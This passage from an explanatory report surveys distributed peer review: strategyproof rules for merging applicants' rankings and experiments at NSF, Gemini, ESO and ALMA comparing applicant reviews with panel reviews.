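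In simulations with 120 items, it came close to plain Borda scoring with lists of nine, and beat Exact Dollar Partition except with lists of five. But the number of winners varies. On average it was usually within one of the target, though very careless raters can push it further off. An organiser who adjusts the threshold afterwards to get exactly T winners loses the guarantee, because a rater could then submit a list that reduces the number of winners and so lowers the threshold. The method therefore suits a funder with some flexibility in its budget better than a telescope with a fixed number of nights.

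*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) examines whether predicting who will get the most nominations can reduce the loss that comes with impartial rules. If each person nominates one other and there is a single prize, the paper's rule picks someone with the most nominations when the prediction is right, and someone with at least half as many when it is wrong. These guarantees concern nominations, not merit, so they don't show how well a similar rule would work with noisy short lists.

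Strategyproof rules also remove the reward for careful reading along with the reward for lying, and Stelmakh and colleagues list reduced effort among the drawbacks of such rules. Nor do the rules stop people from helping friends. Exact Dollar Partition partly protects against this, because an organiser who knows about a friendship can put both people in the same group. The two then don't review each other and can't raise their group's quota, even by acting together.

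### When groups restrict who may review what

In a small field, the only other expert on a topic may be in your own group. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) measured how much grouping worsens the match between reviewers and papers, using submissions to the 2018 ICLR conference. They scored how well each reviewer's expertise matched each paper, then compared the highest total score possible with and without groups.

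Splitting the reviewers into two random halves lost less than 20% of the total match between reviewers and papers. A split that kept well-matched reviewers and papers on opposite sides lost less than 1% when each paper had one reviewer. Review scores in the two halves were similar, so the better split did not seem to put the strong papers on one side. These results assume one author per paper. With the real authorship, which requires keeping co-authors in the same half, random halves lost about 17% and the better split about 12%.

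On the real data, a split into two halves keeps more of the best total match than in the worst case. With seven reviews per proposal, expertise can be distributed so that no such split keeps more than 8/15 of it.

In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) require that reviewers be unable to change the position of any paper with which they have a conflict of interest. They show that a rule based on groups can meet this requirement and still respect some kinds of agreement. For example, if every reviewer ranks the papers they saw from one set above the others they saw, the merged order also places a paper from that set above one outside it whenever some reviewer compared the two. But under mild assumptions about who wrote what, no rule that meets the requirement, with or without groups, can guarantee that one paper finishes above another whenever all the reviewers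 who compared them agree that it is better.

Using more groups can eliminate the loss of expertise. Dhull and colleagues prove that with m reviews per item, 2m+1 groups are always enough to keep the best possible assignment. They draw a line between two people whenever one reviews the other. Each person reviews m others and has m reviewers, so nobody has more than 2m lines. By a standard theorem, the people can then be divided into 2m+1 groups of nearly equal size so that no line joins two members of the same group. For lists of seven, that means 15 groups. Each group would have eight or nine proposals in a round of 130, but only one or two in a round of 25, which is too few for a meaningful contest within a group.

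## Human reviewers: experiments and working review systems

Real raters don't follow an error model, so measuring how well merged short lists work requires collecting lists from people. Most such trials have no correct order to compare the merged one with. One exception is an experiment with countries, films and paintings, whose true order anyone can look up.

### Countries, films and paintings

For *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hadi Hosseini, Debmalya Mandal and Amrit Puhan recruited 432 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The items were 36 countries to rank by population, 36 films by box-office takings and 36 paintings by latest auction price. Each question showed five items spaced six places apart in the true order, such as the 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th. Twelve such sets covered all 36 items, and 16 people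 answered each set in each of nine formats. The formats ranged from naming the best item to ranking all five, and most also asked people to predict how others would answer.

The researchers merged the answers with Borda's rule and with three rules based on head-to-head majorities (Copeland, maximin and Schulze). They compared these with two versions of "surprisingly popular" (SP) voting, which also uses the predictions. When people ranked all five items and predicted a full ranking, the better SP version came closer to the true order than Borda or the other three rules. The gap was widest for paintings, whose prices few people know.

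SP voting picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people believe that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35% know that it is Brasília but expect 70% of people to say São Paulo. The average prediction for São Paulo is then 83%, but only 65% choose it. Brasília is therefore more popular than predicted, and SP voting picks it. The better SP version makes this kind of correction for pairs of items within each set of five, then merges the corrected lists. Borda's rule can do that merging, so the gain comes from correcting the lists rather than from replacing Borda.

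Votes alone can't show whether raters share a misconception. If 65% of raters put one painting above another, the votes are the same whether those raters are right or misinformed, so a rule that uses only votes gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each rater has a 40% chance of ordering a pair correctly, a majority of 11 independent raters is right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Borda totals have the same weakness, because an overrated item wins too many comparisons across the lists.

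It is less clear how much of Borda's deficit in this experiment came from misconceptions. The top six items each appeared in only one of the twelve sets, while items 7 to 30 appeared in two. With accurate raters, the best item would get 16 × 4 = 64 raw points. The seventh-best would come first in one set and second in another, for 16 × 7 = 112. Raw totals would therefore rank items 7 to 18 above the true top six. Dividing each item's total by the points available to it removes this error, so a fair test of Borda on such data needs the normalised score.

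The researchers also fitted a model with two kinds of voters, in which fewer than 20% were experts. Both kinds make random errors around the true order, but the non-experts make more. The voters in this model share no misconception, so votes alone would recover the order if there were enough of them. The model's good fit therefore suggests that many people were guessing, and sixteen answers per set are too few to average out their errors.

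Proposals six places apart in merit are easier to order than neighbours, but a peer-review organiser who doesn't know the true order can't space the lists that way, as this experiment did. On the other hand, applicants know more about their field than most people know about auction prices. To use SP voting, an organiser would have to ask reviewers for both their own ranking and a prediction of everyone else's. NSF asked only for the prediction in its grant pilot.

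### The grant pilot

The National Science Foundation's *FY 2015 Report on the NSF's Merit Review Process* (2016) describes the pilot. In October 2013, the Sensors and Sensing Systems programme received 131 projects, divided them into four groups and sent each applicant seven proposals from their own group. Applicants wrote reviews, rated each proposal from Poor to Excellent, and ranked the seven. Borda points and the bonus for agreement turned the rankings into scores. A programme officer based funding recommendations mainly on the comments, ratings and rankings together, so the scores alone did not decide the awards.

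NSF compared the reviews with those from the same programme between 2007 and 2013, when each proposal usually had three or four reviewers who met as a panel.

| Measure | 2007–2013 | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 = Poor, 5 = Excellent) | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Average spread of scores for one proposal | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Words per review | 265 | 375 |

Reviewers of the same proposal disagreed much more in the pilot than on panels. Standard deviations calculated from three or four scores tend to be too low, but after correcting for this, they are still roughly 0.8 for the pilot and 0.5 for panels. NSF suggests this is because panel members talk to one another before settling on their scores, whereas the applicants reviewing in the pilot did not.

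If the plus-or-minus figures give the spread of the proposals' average scores, the pilot also had smaller differences in quality to detect. Seven reviewers who disagree this much would produce a spread of about 0.3 even if all proposals were equally good. The actual spread was 0.4, so about half of the variance in the averages was probably noise. This calculation uses the ratings, and the rankings may have been somewhat more or less reliable.

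A group of programme directors read 35 of the longer reviews and judged their quality comparable to that of the reviews they usually received, or somewhat lower. NSF saved the cost of panel meetings, and the programme officer had less work overall, although finding conflicts of interest took more time at the start.

The programme received more projects than in any of its previous 14 rounds, although NSF had hoped the extra work would discourage people from submitting several proposals or resubmitting old ones. A simpler change, dropping deadlines, reduced submissions to an NSF earth-science programme from 187 in 2011 to 87 in 2013.

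The pilot shows that the scheme is practical and cheap. It gives no direct evidence that the scheme found the best proposals, because NSF's account includes no panel ranking of the 131 projects.

### Gemini's nine proposals

The Gemini Observatory compared applicants' reviews with a committee's on a very small scale (Mason, Côté and colleagues, 2014, *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program*). After the March 2014 deadline, its Canadian office asked 29 applicants to review one another's proposals. Nine agreed, and eight completed the reviews. Because there were so few proposals, each reviewer had to review all the others, except those with which they had a conflict of interest. They graded each proposal from 1 to 5, and the organisers averaged the grades.

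The two proposals that the applicants liked best came third and fourth of the nine in the committee's order. The three they liked least were also the committee's bottom three, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if the two orders were unrelated. The mismatch at the top proves little, because two proposals picked at random would miss both of the committee's favourites 58% of the time. The nine did not include the proposals that the committee rated highest in the whole round.

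Gemini guaranteed the winning project up to ten hours of high-priority observing, though the committee would have placed it in the second priority band.

Six of the seven participants who gave feedback opposed marking down a reviewer's own proposal because the reviewer disagreed with the group. They worried about first-time reviewers and honest differences of opinion. Critics of NSF's bonus raised the same objections.

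### The European Southern Observatory's parallel review

*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger comparison, which ESO ran in late 2018 with 172 volunteers. Each volunteer had submitted a proposal that ESO's panels were also assessing. Each graded eight proposals on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades. The results did not affect who got telescope time.

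The volunteers were fairly typical of ESO's applicants in gender and seniority. For 60 of them, the researchers imitated the panels by sorting them into four broad topics and drawing proposals at random within each. For the other 112, software compared the text of the proposals with each reviewer's publications and chose four proposals close to the reviewer's expertise, two moderately close and two far from it. Agreement between reviewers was about the same in both groups.

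At ESO, three referees first grade each proposal at home, and a panel of six then meets to discuss and regrade all but the weakest. An earlier study, *Peer-Review Under Review* (Patat, 2018), used about 15,000 proposals from eight years to measure how well ESO's referees agreed before such meetings. The table combines the two studies and shows how much of one side's top quarter was also in the other's.

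| Orders compared | Share of the top quarter in common |
|---|---|
| Two random orders | 25% |
| Two panel referees | 33% |
| Two applicants | 33% |
| One applicant and one panel referee | 31% |
| Two sets of three panel referees | 43% |
| Two sets of three applicants | 41% |
| All the applicants and the panels, before the panels met | 37% |
| All the applicants and the panels, after the panels met | 26% |
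| The panels before and after their own meeting | 56% |

Two applicants agree about as often as two panel referees do, which is only slightly more often than chance. Nearly one in five of the proposals that one applicant put in the top quarter were put in the bottom quarter by another. These results suggest that applicants judge much as panel referees do, but they don't show that either group judges well.

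The merged orders shared 16 of their top 43 proposals (37%) before the panels met, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Kerzendorf and colleagues expected an overlap of about 51%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, from a simulation based on the panels' past behaviour. The observed overlap was lower, but random variation could easily explain the difference.

After the panels met, the overlap was 9 out of 34, almost exactly what two random orders would share. By then the panels had set aside 36 of the 172 proposals as too weak to discuss. The remaining proposals were more alike and so harder to order consistently, which probably explains part of the fall in overlap, but discussion explains more of it. The meetings also moved 15 of the panels' own 34 leading proposals out of the top quarter.

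The Gemini and ESO trials used grades, so they are evidence about applicants as reviewers, not about Borda scoring. Grades let a reviewer call all eight proposals excellent, which a ranked list can't do, but generous and strict reviewers use the scale differently. ESO normally corrects for this by shifting and stretching each referee's grades to a common average and spread. That works for panel members who read more than 60 proposals, but eight grades are too few to estimate a reviewer's grading habits reliably. Ranked lists avoid the problem because every reviewer gives out the same set of points.

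### ALMA's Cycle 8

ALMA was the first observatory to award most of its observing time through applicants' reviews. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, report on the 2021 round, in which 1,016 reviewers ranked 1,497 proposals. For each proposal, one member of its team ranked ten others from 1 to 10. ALMA collected nearly 15,000 ranks and sorted the proposals by their average rank, which gives the Borda order when all lists have the same length. Before averaging, staff rescaled the ranks in the handful of shorter lists.

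In Cycle 7, the previous main round, panel members had typically read 75 proposals each. Almost all the applicants returned their lists on time, and ALMA cancelled only one proposal because its reviewer never submitted a list. Panels still handled the 238 largest requests.

No panel ranked the same 1,497 proposals, so ALMA compared how widely each proposal's ranks varied. To make the panels comparable, staff randomly drew ten of the proposals that each of 158 panel members had scored in Cycle 7 and ranked them by that member's scores. They also simulated perfectly accurate reviewers and reviewers who ranked at random.

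| Source of the ranks | Typical spread of one proposal's ranks |
|---|---|
| Accurate reviewers (simulated) | 1.1 |
| Panel members after discussion | 2.0 |
| Panel members before discussion | 2.4 |
| Applicants | 2.6 |
| Random order (simulated) | 2.9 |

Applicants disagreed slightly more than panel members did before their meeting, and both groups' rankings were closer to random than to accurate. Only 10% to 20% of the variance in a single rank seems to come from differences between proposals. Averaging ten ranks helps a great deal. By a rough calculation, two separate sets of ten applicants would agree on between half and three-fifths of the top quarter of proposals.

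Panel members see one another's scores before they vote again, so their scores would converge even if the most persuasive member were wrong. The narrower spread after discussion therefore doesn't show that meeting brings panels closer to the truth. After discussion, the panels still disagreed about the middle of the order roughly as much as the applicants did.

#### Topics and expertise

ALMA matched 94% of its assignments to keywords that described the reviewer's expertise. This probably improved the reviews, but it meant most proposals competed mainly within their own field. Donovan Meyer and colleagues found that the five scientific categories did equally well in the merged order and saw no sign of bias between them. However, ranked lists produce this result almost automatically, since any group ranked only against itself gets the same average. With more than 90% of assignments inside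 the reviewer's main category, even a large difference in quality between categories would hardly show in the merged order.

The few assignments that crossed fields suggest that reviewers' familiarity with a proposal affects how they rank it. Reviewers gave slightly better ranks than average to proposals they said they knew something about, and clearly worse ranks to those they said they knew little or nothing about. The effect on the final order was small because such proposals were spread over all the categories.

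#### Choosing the rule

ALMA considered replacing the mean rank with the Plackett–Luce model, which accounts for the strength of the other proposals each one was ranked against. Staff tested both methods on simulated rankings, using the actual assignment of proposals to reviewers. With accurate reviewers, proposals were typically 82 places from their true position under the mean rank and about 27 places under Plackett–Luce. Once reviewers' own errors reached 500 places, the two methods did equally well.

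On the real rankings, Plackett–Luce moved some proposals from the bottom quarter of the mean-rank order into the second quarter. Adding constraints to the model removed these jumps, but the results then depended on how strong the constraints were. ALMA kept the mean rank, which applicants can check for themselves. This is a sensible choice when disagreement between reviewers has a much larger effect than chance in which proposals each reviewer is assigned.

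Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank would have moved proposals by an average of 32 places out of 1,497, and eight of them by more than 100. Such a choice of rule can therefore decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

#### Lists turned upside down by mistake

In an earlier ALMA trial with 249 proposals, at least two reviewers gave rank 1 to the weakest proposal instead of the strongest. An accidental reversal does as much damage as a deliberate one. ALMA therefore replaced the menus on its review site with a list that reviewers reorder by dragging.

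To check whether this worked, staff took 400 lists from Cycle 8 and tried to guess from the written comments alone which end was the top. They got all 400 right, though some took a second attempt with more comments, so they found no reversed lists. With 99% confidence, fewer than 20 of the 1,497 lists were reversed. A grant funder could run the same check before announcing results, since it needs no extra reviews. It would also catch a reviewer who cheated by reversing a list but wrote honest comments.

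### Why agreement with a panel is not accuracy

A second panel would also disagree with the first, so not every difference between the applicants' order and the panel's order is an error by the applicants.

Patat used a model in which every proposal has a true grade and each referee sees that grade with a random error. Errors with a standard deviation 1.7 times that of the true grades best explain the disagreement in ESO's data. Patat then simulated panels of different sizes grading the same proposals independently, without a meeting.

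| Referees per panel | Share of the top quarter in common between two panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 100 | 86% |

A panel of six puts only 64% of the truly best quarter in its own top quarter. A perfect method would therefore agree with such a panel on 64% of the top quarter, while a second, equally accurate panel would agree with the first panel on about 55%. ESO's trial, with its standard deviation of 11 percentage points, was far too small to detect this difference of about nine points.

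Given the same figures, we can't tell from disagreement alone who is wrong. If applicants and a panel agree on only half of their top quarter, most likely each missed some good proposals that the other found. A funder could learn more by having two panels and two sets of applicants review the same proposals, and checking whether applicants differ from panels more than the panels differ from each other.

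High agreement between the two groups would not settle the question either, because both may share the same biases. Patat's "true grade" is in effect the average grade that infinitely many similar referees would give, so it includes any bias they all share.

In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, tested how much two committees can differ by sending 166 papers to both and telling each to accept 22.5%. Patat reports that the second committee rejected 57% of the papers that the first had accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. Patat's model, fitted only to telescope proposals, predicts the same 57% for papers with three reviewers each. This match suggests that the disagreement is a general feature of peer review, not just of astronomy, although with so few papers the true figure could have been anywhere between 40% and 75%.

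Grant reviewers are no more consistent. In a 1981 study that Patat also cites, a second set of reviewers evaluated 150 proposals to NSF. The researchers concluded that an application's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happened to get.

Applicants' satisfaction is an even weaker measure. ALMA's applicants rated 73% of the comments they received as helpful, but they gave much better ratings to comments that came with a good rank.

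### Who uses it now

Astronomy has adopted the method on a large scale. In ESO's round for the year from May 2026, applicants reviewed about 900 proposals. ALMA has used applicants' rankings again since Cycle 8, including in the two rounds that Berker and colleagues analysed. After its trial, Gemini introduced applicants' reviews for a fast channel that has monthly deadlines and can use up to 10% of the observatory's time.

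According to Donovan Meyer and colleagues, outside astronomers review the Hubble Space Telescope's smaller proposals, and each reads a few without conferring with the others. Because these reviewers aren't competing for telescope time, they have no motive to mark down rivals. But Hubble's staff have to find volunteers, while ESO and ALMA can make reviewing a condition of applying.

Grant funders have been slower. NSF extended or copied several of the other review experiments described in its 2015 report, such as removing deadlines, but announced no second round of this one. The US Department of Agriculture ran its own pilot in 2016, but Kerzendorf and colleagues noted that the department had not published the results.

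In April 2026 the National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, presented a review of how the agency chooses proposals. The review concluded that competition based on expert review is the best way to award funds, and that programme directors should have more power over decisions and the mix of projects they support. Applicants are experts too, so using their rankings as advice is compatible with these conclusions. A rule that automatically funded the top T proposals would be harder to reconcile with them.
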